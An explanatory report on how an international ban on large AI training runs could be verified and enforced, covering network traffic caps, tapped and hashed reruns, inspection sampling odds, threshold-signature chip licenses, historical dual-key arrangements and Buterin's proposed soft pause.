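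One proposal is to cap the traffic between groups of chips, so that inference can continue but large-scale training cannot. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it on two computers with two older Nvidia chips each. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second between the computers, while generating text produced about 10 kilobytes. Generating images came closest to their proposed cap of one megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the cap, so a working system would need an exception for it, which a cheater might exploit.

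They also tried to evade the cap with a training method called DiLoCo, in which the computers work separately for 500 steps before comparing results. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. At one megabyte a second, the transfer would still take more than a day. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concluded that the cap withstood this attempt, though better algorithms could weaken it further. Their monitoring software also ran on the inspected computers, where a dishonest host could alter it, so real inspectors would want separate devices.

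A traffic cap doesn't limit what an isolated group of chips can compute. An isolated server with eight H100s would need about four years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP. A rack of 72 chips would need about 160 days at the same speed per chip, and newer chips are faster. The cap would work best if it applied to small groups and if inspectors periodically wiped the groups' memory.

### Rerunning work without seeing it

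To check what a data center computed, inspectors could repeat some of its work and compare the results. They would first need a record that the host could not rewrite, which network taps could provide. A tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, and stock exchanges already use taps. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommends starting with the few fiber lines that connect a site to the outside world. In principle, all instructions from outside and all results sent back cross those lines. Cankaya estimates that taps there would cost less than 0.01 percent of the price of the data center, and that taps on the much heavier traffic between chips would cost between 0.2 and 1.5 percent.

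Inspectors could not be allowed to read the traffic, because it would contain secrets that the host wants to protect. The taps would record only hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. Both governments would receive the hashes, while the host kept the original data and a log of what each stretch of traffic was for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for taps in which each side's processors check the other's hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's equipment.

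In the design from *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random. The host must bring the matching data into a sealed room on the site, with no open connection to the outside, and fails the test if it cannot produce the data. Each side's own small computer there checks that the data produces the recorded hashes. A faster machine then repeats the work from the same inputs. This machine never receives the host's reported result, so it cannot copy the answer even if it is rigged. If the two sides' computers agree, one short message leaves the room, normally just that the sample passed.

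As with counting chips, a small sample can be enough. If one percent of the records were false, 300 random reruns would very probably catch one, whether the site had a hundred thousand records or a billion. The design relies on this to deter cheating, because being caught even once would expose a violation the state wants to keep secret. This deterrent is weaker for an AI ban than for most agreements. Cheating makes sense if the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, and a state that thought superintelligence would put it beyond punishment would hardly count the penalty.

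Reruns catch false records, but a host could try to keep forbidden work out of the records. It might hide small amounts of data inside ordinary-looking answers and use them to coordinate secret training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that to rule this out with confidence, inspectors would have to account for more than 95 percent of the chips' computing, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or rerun work precisely enough to cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 percent. Its author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of these.

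A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, and the same program can give slightly different results on different chips. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but excusing every mismatch would always give a cheater an excuse. The two sides would have to run tests to learn how often innocent mismatches occur, and agree in advance on how far an investigation of a mismatch could go.

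### The Oxford proposal for a shared data center

Cryptographers have worked for decades on ways to run an agreed program on private data and prove the result without revealing the data, according to a Lawfare article on a possible agreement between the United States and China. Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data center that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. Each state's own data centers would produce hashes of their work. If challenged, a state would send the underlying data, encrypted, to the neutral center. The center would confirm that the data matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the verdict.

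Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the hashes. One is confidential computing, already available on some leading AI chips, in which the chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement of which program it ran. The other is narrow-purpose verification hardware outside the AI chips, such as hashing devices in the network equipment. These devices could be simple enough for both sides to inspect, and an older chip factory could make them while both sides watched. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install them in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how difficult or expensive the network devices would be at scale.

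Overall, they judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They based this on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers would learn to train large models across many small sites and that armed forces would use AI for secret work.

A neutral data center could also ease the conflict that separated New START from Open Skies, between collecting detailed data and sharing it widely. Every party to the ban could receive the same verdict on an American or Chinese site without seeing the data behind it. But other countries would have reason to believe the verdict only if they also helped build and guard the center. If the United States and China ran it alone, they could agree to overlook each other's violations. Its location would matter too, because a host government that left the agreement could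 seize the building.

The sealed-room design avoids that risk by keeping the checks at each site, so confidential data never has to leave the host's premises. But it would require many more guarded rooms, each with equipment from both sides.

### What the 2026 pilots have tested

Two companies are building parts of such a system. One of them, Amodo, is installing network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and rerunning the work they record, but its summer 2026 account of the project includes no results. Amodo has also built a device that limits the network traffic of a single server tray, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin count as a success that supports their own findings.

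Lucid Computing, a startup, is preparing a test on two servers with eight H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says the equipment should be able to prove where the chips are, how the institute is using them, and which model they have loaded. The institute has its own red team, experts who try to break the system. Lucid is not allowed to see their plan in advance, and the results will be public even if they are bad. To pass, the system must estimate the chips' computing from their power use to within 10 percent, and detect both unauthorized movement of the chips and excess network traffic. Lucid has allowed 18 months for the test, and there are no results yet.

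Lucid Computing writes that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster the MIRI draft would allow outside a declared site, and nobody has worked out how to extend the method to 100,000 chips. According to Amodo's assessment of the field, which Lucid reports, the algorithms for classifying work by rerunning it have made significant progress, but work on securing the rerun computers and installing taps is behind schedule, and attempts to break the rerun systems have not started. In both projects the host wants the equipment to succeed, whereas a rival government would have far more money and a reason to make it fail.

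On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims about AI, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They aim for less than a ban, and they caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing with governments and companies. A 2026 report from the American think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data center, which would allow testing at a more realistic scale.

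### Inspection without secrecy

A government that didn't want to wait for these tools could let the inspectors see almost everything. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and question employees, but could not change anything. Companies already collect most of this information. The paper concedes that trade secrets would leak, but argues that spies, hackers and employees who change jobs already carry them to rivals.

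Inspectors with this access could also look for banned research that taps and power meters can't detect. The MIRI draft bans research that makes training more efficient, and a researcher can do some of that work with a few chips and a whiteboard. An inspector who reads the team's messages might notice it.

Lost secrecy would do more harm under a ban than the proposal suggests. The proposal assumes that leaks merely bring two competitors level, but under a ban, knowledge of how to train models with less computing power would be most valuable to a government planning to cheat, and its inspectors would be collecting it legally. The proposal is also written for companies, and neither government is likely to let the other read its armed forces' internal messages.

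### Looking for undeclared sites

A challenge inspection can show whether an undeclared building holds AI chips on a particular day, but only if the inspectors already know which building to visit. A host with a few days' warning could remove the evidence, since a cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Governments may also be reluctant to request these inspections, because an accuser risks exposing its intelligence sources and could be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but by 2025 no state had requested one.

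Satellites can help inspectors decide where to look. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size need distinctive cooling plants. One image classifier found every site above that size in its test sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. Overflights give sharper pictures, but the host can refuse them. Neither method shows what the chips are doing, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried hard could hide even a site with 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

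### How many visits would be enough

Inspectors could start visiting data centers now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. To estimate what a limited number of visits could achieve, suppose a country has 200 declared sites, two of which are breaking the rules. Inspectors visit 18 different sites a year, as under New START, choosing them at random and always recognizing a violation when they visit.

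The chance that they miss both sites in a year is (182 × 181) / (200 × 199), or about 83 percent, so they have about a 17 percent chance of catching at least one. If the violations continue and the inspectors choose sites at random again each year, the chance of catching at least one over five years is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61 percent. The table shows the effect of a larger quota, and of having only one site to find.

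| Visits a year | Two violating sites, 1 year | Two violating sites, 5 years | One violating site, 1 year | One violating site, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17% | 61% | 9% | 38% |
| 50 | 44% | 94% | 25% | 76% |
| 100 | 75% | 99.9% | 50% | 97% |
| 155 | 95% | over 99.9% | 78% | 99.9% |

An enforcer with a secret project might need only one site, so the right-hand columns are more relevant. Five years would also be a long time to wait, because if the hidden program tripled its efficiency each year, its chips would by then be doing the work of 243 times as many. Inspectors would have to visit 155 of the 200 sites within a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of two violating sites.

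These figures assume that a visit reveals past violations as well as current ones. Without records, inspectors would have to arrive during the forbidden run, which can be short. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. If it did so once during the year, one randomly timed visit would have about a 3 percent chance of coinciding with the run. With 18 visits spread over 200 sites, the chance of catching it falls to about 0.3 percent. A visiting scheme therefore needs taps and stored hashes, which would let an inspector who came in December check what the chips had done in March.

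With permanent inspectors at all 200 sites, no one would have to choose which sites to visit, and the remaining risk would be that inspectors failed to notice a violation. If two sites were violating the ban and each resident team had a 50 percent chance of noticing within a year, at least one team would succeed 75 percent of the time. Inspectors who made 18 random visits, with the same chance of noticing a violation at each site they visited, would succeed only about 9 percent of the time. Placing resident teams at just the 20 largest sites would be cheaper but would do little against a cheater who used smaller ones. If two of the other 180 sites were violating the ban, 18 random visits among them would have a 19 percent chance of finding at least one violator, even if the visitors missed nothing.

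### Military sites

An exemption for military sites would make all these numbers irrelevant. If a state could close ten of its 200 sites to inspectors, it would put any forbidden work in those ten, and inspectors could visit the other 190 every day without finding it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could exempt the weapons sites of five countries because it allowed those countries to have the weapons. An AI ban would forbid the same training runs to everyone, so it could not allow them at military sites.

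The MIRI draft's compromise of more automated monitoring and less physical access could work only if the monitoring showed inspectors as much as a visit would. Measuring electricity use at the fence would not be enough. Data centers with H100s use about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, so a military site with a 100-kilowatt supply could run about 100 chips and perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four months.

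Taps and hashes suit secret sites better, because they reveal nothing readable and inspectors can use the same test on an army's computers as on a company's. Foreign inspectors would still need some physical access, because a tap records only the cable it is attached to and they would have to confirm that data had no other way in or out. This would be least intrusive before any secret work began. After that, the host could cover everything except the taps and cables, much as Brazil put panels around its centrifuges at Resende. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that a later inspection would expose as little as possible.

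Armed forces may also want to hide where their data centers are, since a rival that knew the location could bomb them. Harack and colleagues suggest, as an open research question, studying data centers built into containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. Monitoring equipment would have to travel with the container, and the inspectors would have to trust its reports without being able to visit.

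Weapons that carry AI are a harder problem. Harack and colleagues expect that, even after five years of work, states would have only a limited ability to verify detailed rules for them. A ban on training could exclude most of these weapons, because a drone usually runs a finished model rather than training one. Inspectors would instead need access to the data centers where the armed forces train the models, which the military might consider its most secret sites.

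## Shared keys for restricted computing power

An inspector can report a forbidden training run, but the run continues until somebody stops the chips. Under a shared-key scheme, each chip would need a signed operating license that soon expires, and it would stop by itself unless several parties signed the renewal. Whether this restrains an enforcer depends mostly on how many parties must sign.

### Three ways to divide control

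Every secret signing key has a matching public key, which lets anyone check signatures but not make them. If one government held the only secret key for the world's AI chips, it alone would decide which chips ran. Under a k-of-n quorum, at least k of the n keyholders have to sign, so no single party can make that decision.

In the simplest arrangement, each keyholder has its own key pair. Five governments could each make one, and the chip would store all five public keys and accept any license with three valid signatures. Many Bitcoin users protect shared funds this way. Boneh and Komlo point out in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* that such signatures identify the signers. If three of a bank's five executives approve a fraudulent transfer, anyone who checks the signature can see which three. The combined signature gets longer with each signer, but this hardly matters with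 only five keyholders.

Secret sharing divides a single key into pieces. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, used the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points a parabola, and so on. To let any three of five people recover a key, a dealer draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key and gives each person one point on it. Brandão, Davidson and colleagues (2019), in *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, work through a toy example in which the key is 6 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer's curve is

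p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x² (mod 11)

and the five people receive p(1) = 1, p(2) = 1, p(3) = 6, p(4) = 5 and p(5) = 9. The first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × p(1) − 3 × p(2) + p(3) = 3 − 3 + 6 = 6. Two people learn nothing, because for each of the eleven possible keys exactly one such curve passes through their two points.

Secret sharing protects a key in storage, but the holders of its shares have to reassemble it to sign anything. Shamir imagined a device that rebuilds the key from three executives' cards, signs a check and then destroys the key. Anyone who secretly altered the device to keep a copy of the key could sign alone from then on, and so could the dealer who made the key. Rival governments would be unlikely to trust the device or the dealer.

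With a threshold signature, each holder uses its piece of the key to compute part of a signature, and a coordinator combines the parts without anyone reassembling the key. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one method, which takes two rounds of messages and produces a signature that looks as if one signer had made it. The holders can also generate the key jointly, without a dealer. A chosen signer can make an attempt fail by refusing to finish, and the others must then start again without it.

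A signature made with a shared key normally hides who took part, because it looks like one party's signature. That suits a company that doesn't want attackers to know how many of its servers they must break into. Under an AI ban it would be a serious drawback, since a license for a forbidden cluster wouldn't show which governments had approved it. Boneh and Komlo designed a signature scheme that hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a separate tracing key identify them. The parties to a ban would then have to agree on who held the tracing key, or divide that key too.

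| | Separate signatures | Secret sharing | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public keys on the chip | One per keyholder | One | One |
| What a license reveals | Who signed | Nothing about who took part | Nothing about who took part, unless there is a tracing key |
| Who could act alone | Nobody | The dealer, or whoever copies the rebuilt key | Nobody, if the holders made the key together |

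Separate signatures look like the best choice for a ban because they leave evidence and rely on familiar methods. NIST, the US standards agency, is still working toward standards for threshold methods. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited proposals in January, and NIST was still hosting preview talks on them in October. Brandão and colleagues also caution that a quorum does not guarantee better security, since the extra machines and the links between them give attackers more targets.

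### How an operating license works

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop. The chip therefore has to stop whenever permission to run fails to arrive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the most detailed design of this kind to Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

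1. The manufacturer spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls something the chip cannot work without, such as a switch that routes data. Each also stores an allowance of operations, which is zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. Each block generates a random number 128 bits long.
3. The chip sends these numbers, about 10 kilobytes in all, to the keyholders, probably through its owner.
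4. If the keyholders approve, they sign each number with their secret keys, which never leave their own premises.
5. Each block checks that the signature belongs to the number it has just generated and matches the public keys fixed in its circuit. If so, it adds an agreed amount to its allowance.
6. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's calculations fail.

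To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Taking the chip apart to find a key would be useless, because the chip contains only public keys. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 percent of an H100.

The random number prevents an owner from using an old license again. Petrie estimates the chance that a new number happens to match one from an earlier license by assuming a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, two licenses per block per day, and five years of use. These figures multiply to

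10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licenses.

The paper gives 36 × 10¹², which is about ten times too many. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible 128-bit numbers, so the chance of a match is about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁶. The design is therefore slightly safer than the paper's figure of 10⁻²⁵ implies. An attacker who made a block draw a billion new numbers every second for a year would have about one chance in three billion of a single match, which would unlock one block out of thousands. This assumes that the numbers are truly random. In case an attacker finds a way to bias them, Petrie suggests giving some blocks a serial number and a counter instead.

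Fixing the public keys in the circuit stops anyone from swapping them later, but it also fixes who the keyholders are. With separate signatures, a government that left the ban would remain a keyholder for every chip already made, and a new member could sign only for new chips. A divided key is more flexible because, as Shamir observed, the holders can issue new pieces of the same key, so the public key on the chip stays valid. But the old pieces still work together, so former members who kept enough of them could go on signing.

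Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, so that an owner whose connection fails has time to restore it or to carry the numbers out on a storage device. That would be too long for an AI ban, because a site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 28 hours for a forbidden run. A half-day license would limit that site to about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but a site ten times larger could still cross the 10²⁴ line.

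*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes measuring each chip's allowance in FLOPs, so that a large training run would require new approval. A FLOP allowance would not separate forbidden work from permitted work either. The forbidden run, spread over 10,000 chips, uses 10²⁰ FLOP per chip in 28 hours, and a chip answering customers' questions at the same speed would use as much in that time. Petrie thinks later versions could license only particular models or approved tasks. Until then, keyholders would need evidence from inspectors' network taps and reruns to decide whether a site should get its next license.

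Chips already in use do not contain these blocks. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) think manufacturers might add a simpler license check to some existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level code that runs inside a chip. A skilled attacker can sometimes defeat such a check by disturbing the chip's voltage as it verifies a signature.

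### Dual keys for the Thor missiles

Britain and the United States shared control of 60 American Thor missiles, which Royal Air Force crews operated in eastern England and the Midlands from 1959 to 1963. Each missile had a 1.44-megaton nuclear warhead and a range of 1,500 miles. The British government faced criticism at home over American nuclear weapons on its soil, and during the negotiations it asked for wording that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*).

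The 1958 agreement made any launch a joint decision. The squadrons received orders through separate British and American chains of command. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Both keys were needed for a nuclear strike, so either government could prevent one by doing nothing.

The physical keys were less secure than the agreement. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault on every missile. Another launch officer recalled that thinking of ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played". The United States never fitted the missiles with the coded locks it later put on other nuclear weapons. Twigge and Scott think British crews could possibly have armed the missiles without American consent, but find it almost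 inconceivable that the single American at the launch controls could have overridden the British. The British had physical control of the missiles, just as a state would have physical control of the chips in its own data centers.

The two governments also gave up a safeguard to allow faster launches. They had planned to store the warheads separately, but fetching them from the central store would have delayed a launch by up to 57 hours. In 1960 they agreed to keep the warheads fitted, so that a launch took 15 minutes. An American briefing warned the secretary of state that the only real American control was then possession of one of the firing keys. Keyholders of AI chips would face similar pressure to issue longer licenses, because short ones inconvenience every honest user.

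Dual keys suited the Thor missiles because the missiles sat idle, and both governments could withhold consent for years without losing anything. A data center has to run all day, so if it needed signatures from Washington and Beijing, a dispute between them would stop it within days.

### Key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

Computers find websites through a directory system whose top level, the root zone, points to the servers for .com, .org and every country's addresses. Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures so that computers can detect forged entries. The American company Verisign signs the entries with its own key, which computers trust because it is signed with a higher-level key, the root key. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key.

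The root key sits inside tamper-resistant machines at two guarded sites, in Virginia and California. Switching a machine on takes three of seven volunteers called crypto officers. IANA, which handles ICANN's work on the root zone, requires them to come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign (*Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy*, 2025). Each officer has a smart card. The policy prints the code that unlocks all the cards, so their protection depends on the building, where they are kept in deposit boxes inside a safe. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists two more people, each of whom opens one of the two safes. Seven other volunteers hold pieces of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them are needed to restore that key.

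Four times a year, officers meet at one of the sites and the organizers film the whole procedure, according to slides by Filip, one of the officers. Another participant reported on the blog of LACNIC, Latin America's internet address registry, that four officers attended the 57th ceremony in April 2025. Verisign submits its keys a month or two in advance, and the officers enable the machine to sign them for the next calendar quarter. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes the quarter as nine slots of about ten days. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days. Since 2020 the operator has been able to prepare signatures further ahead if it fears a later ceremony cannot take place.

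The system has worked for more than 15 years, but the officers who hold its keys only have to check that the staff follow the procedure, and none of them would gain an advantage over the others by refusing to attend. All the machines are also in the United States, and rival governments would probably not accept that arrangement for the keys to their data centers.

Operating licenses would also be far more numerous. In Petrie's example, a billion security blocks need two licenses a day, so every participating keyholder would make about 23,000 signatures a second. Only a computer working from a list of approved sites could do that. The keyholders' secret keys would have to stay in constant use on machines that hackers could try to reach, whereas the root key is active only during a ceremony.

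### Permission to run and the power to stop

If k of n keyholders must sign a license, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chip by refusing. With five keyholders, one refusal is enough if all five must sign, but all five must refuse if any one signature is sufficient. Shamir similarly noted in 1979 that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that can paralyze the group, while a well-chosen quorum lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it.

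Suppose that five keyholders face a request they ought to reject, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of signing anyway. If all five must sign, the chance of a wrongful approval is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. Now suppose they face a request they ought to approve, and each has a 10 percent chance of withholding its signature. The license fails unless all five behave, so the chance of a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If any one signature suffices, the two figures swap. If three must sign, both errors require exactly three or more keyholders to misbehave, and the chance of each is

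10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86 percent.

| Signatures required | Wrongful approval | Wrongful halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These are the chances for one decision. Over ten disputed decisions, a three-of-five quorum would have about an 8 percent chance of at least one error. By the same method, the root zone's three-of-seven quorum would have a 2.6 percent chance of wrongful approval per decision and only a 0.02 percent chance of a wrongful halt, which is sensible for a system whose failure would disrupt the whole internet.

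An AI ban would have reason to lean the other way for large training runs, because its advocates think a single forbidden run could kill everyone, while a halted run can resume once the signatures arrive. Wrongly halting everything else would do much more damage, since hospitals and banks may depend on the same data centers. Keys would also be easy to lose. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed all the keys, the chips would never run again, and with a five-of-five quorum, losing just one key would have the same effect. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

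Requiring different quorums for different work could reduce the conflict. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes licenses that cover only particular actions, such as certain kinds of training. One or two signatures might then keep ordinary services running, while a large training run would need four. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar division, in which every major party could veto the use of chips for AI research but not for serving users. Either scheme needs hardware that can reliably distinguish the two kinds of work, which Petrie's on-off switch cannot do.

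An expired license could also slow a chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) objects that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design from the research organization RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. This would keep a few essential services running but be a weak barrier at the largest sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 1 percent would still match 1,000 H100s at full speed, which could finish a forbidden run in about 12 days.

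### When keyholders are allies

The figures in the table hold only if the keyholders act independently, and governments often do not. Suppose that a powerful state holds one of the five keys and two allies that rely on it for defense hold two more. If the allies always follow its lead, the state controls three signatures, enough to decide the outcome under a three-of-five quorum whatever the other two keyholders do. The chance of a wrongful approval then rises from 0.9 percent to 10 percent, and so does the chance of a wrongful halt.

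Suppose weaker pressure led each ally to follow the powerful state's misuse only half the time, and each ally otherwise kept its own 10 percent chance of misusing its key. The chance of wrongful approval would still be about 4.3 percent, about five times the figure for independent keyholders.

Requiring four signatures would help against a bloc of three that always acts together, because the bloc would also need one of the two outsiders to sign. That would cut the chance of wrongful approval to 1.9 percent. But the bloc could still halt the chips by itself, and the chance of a wrongful halt would be about 11 percent.

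Adding keyholders would not solve the problem if they answered to the same government. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc. When setting a quorum, negotiators would do better to treat all the keyholders one government could pressure as one than to count each key separately. Separate signatures would at least show if allies always signed together, but not whether they agreed or gave way to pressure. Secret collusion between rivals would be even harder to detect.

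### Licenses that favor the enforcer

In Petrie's design, a license works only with the random numbers that one chip has just generated, so keyholders can approve one chip and refuse another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if a government claims a shipment of chips has gone missing, the other parties could refuse to license those chips, which would give them some assurance that the government had not hidden the chips in a secret data center. But Aarne and Petrie also warn that an authority with this power could arbitrarily restrict particular users. An enforcer could renew its own licenses on time and find technical reasons to delay everyone else's.

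A quorum could prevent this, as long as the enforcer does not control too many keys. Let b be the number of keys it controls, including those of allies it can pressure. It cannot license itself alone if b is less than k. It cannot deny licenses to others if the remaining n − b keyholders are enough to sign without it. Both conditions hold when

b < k ≤ n − b.

If there are five keyholders and the enforcer controls only its own key, a quorum of two, three or four would work. If the enforcer controls two keys, the quorum must be exactly three. If it controls three, no quorum would work, and the parties would need at least seven keyholders and a quorum of four.

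A scheme that gives keys only to the United States and China, the two initial members of the Executive Council in the MIRI draft, cannot prevent both unilateral licensing and unilateral shutdown. If either signature were enough, each country could license its own forbidden run. If both were necessary, each could shut down the other's chips. Each country's main protection would then be the threat to do the same in return, which would not deter a country that had secretly learned to bypass its own locks. Aarne and Petrie describe this danger for the signed software updates that their proposed chips would need, and it would also apply to licenses. A party that had escaped the restrictions could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips.

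Adding neutral keyholders would fix the quorum arithmetic but might not satisfy the great powers. Under a three-of-five quorum, three smaller states could license themselves and refuse licenses to the United States and China. Aarne and Petrie make the same objection to letting a supermajority of states change the rules on chips, and they expect major states to insist on a veto. But a state that can veto licenses can also stop other countries' chips. As long as keyholders can sign for one chip and not another, a great power must either risk being cut off by a group of other states or accept a veto that its rivals could also use to cut it off. This is why Buterin proposed signatures that are valid for every chip at once.

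## Hardware rules that bind every party's chips equally

In Buterin's design, all industrial AI chips would depend on one shared permission, so they would all run or all stop. In a design by Aarne and Petrie, every chip would enforce the same rules, and the leading states could change them only by signing together.

### One permission for every chip

In *d/acc*, Buterin said he would support his design if he became convinced that legal liability for harm done by AI was not enough. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a small trusted chip that would let the hardware keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. He did not name them.

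In Petrie's off-switch design, each signature approves a random number from one circuit, so it works only on that circuit. Buterin's signatures would be device-independent, meaning they would approve a message that mentions no particular chip, such as one stating that industrial AI chips may run until next Monday. Anyone with a copy of the three signatures could use them on any chip in the world.

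A chip that accepts such a general message has to keep track of the date, or its owner could reuse last month's signatures. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered a protected clock and a counter of the chip's operations. They warned that with a counter, an owner could secretly leave a chip idle to save up running time.

The scheme also fails if the signatures stay secret. The three bodies could sign as usual but send the signatures to only one government, whose chips would then run while everyone else's stopped. As an optional remedy, Buterin suggests that chips could require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together and none can rewrite alone. Every chip owner could then copy the signatures. An AI ban would need this feature, because without it the rules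 bind all chips equally only if the signers choose to publish.

### The soft pause

Buterin wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years if near-superintelligent AI begins to do things that risk catastrophe. He thinks a year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He repeated the proposal in December 2025, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large data centers, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025).

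Much of his case is that the capability would place little burden on developers until somebody used it. He also expects hardware limits to stay effective longer than other rules. California's proposed AI safety law of 2024 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterward DeepSeek-V3 reached the quality of the leading models for about $6 million. The scheme would cover only industrial hardware, and having to fetch a signature every week would make people resist any attempt to extend it to consumer laptops.

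A hardware lock would constrain enforcers mainly by making exemptions harder. A government can excuse its own armed forces from a shutdown it orders by law, but it could not easily excuse them from a lock that works the same way in every chip. Inspectors could check for the lock by examining randomly chosen hardware.

Buterin contrasts his plan with export controls, which assume that one side is trustworthy and the other is not. He also criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. If limits are necessary, Buterin would rather they apply to everyone "on an equal footing". In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) made a similar objection to a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI before their rivals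 and use the lead to make it safe. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, his alternative combines cryptographic checks and international oversight with public access to models. Public access would conflict with a ban, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

The soft pause has practical weaknesses of its own. Any of the three bodies could stop the world's AI chips by accident. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a cyberattack or a budget dispute, the chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would be

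1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14 percent.

Only new chips would have the lock, so governments would have to install it long before they needed it. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and nobody retired older chips, locked chips would make up 90 percent of it after about 3.3 years and 99 percent after about 6.6. This would take longer if a ban slowed chip production.

Researchers could also make up for the lost computing power by training models more efficiently. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, they would offset a 90 percent cut in about 2.1 years and a 99 percent cut in about 4.2. They would probably need longer, because their experiments use compute too. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap and expects laptops to be able to do what supercomputers do now in about five years.

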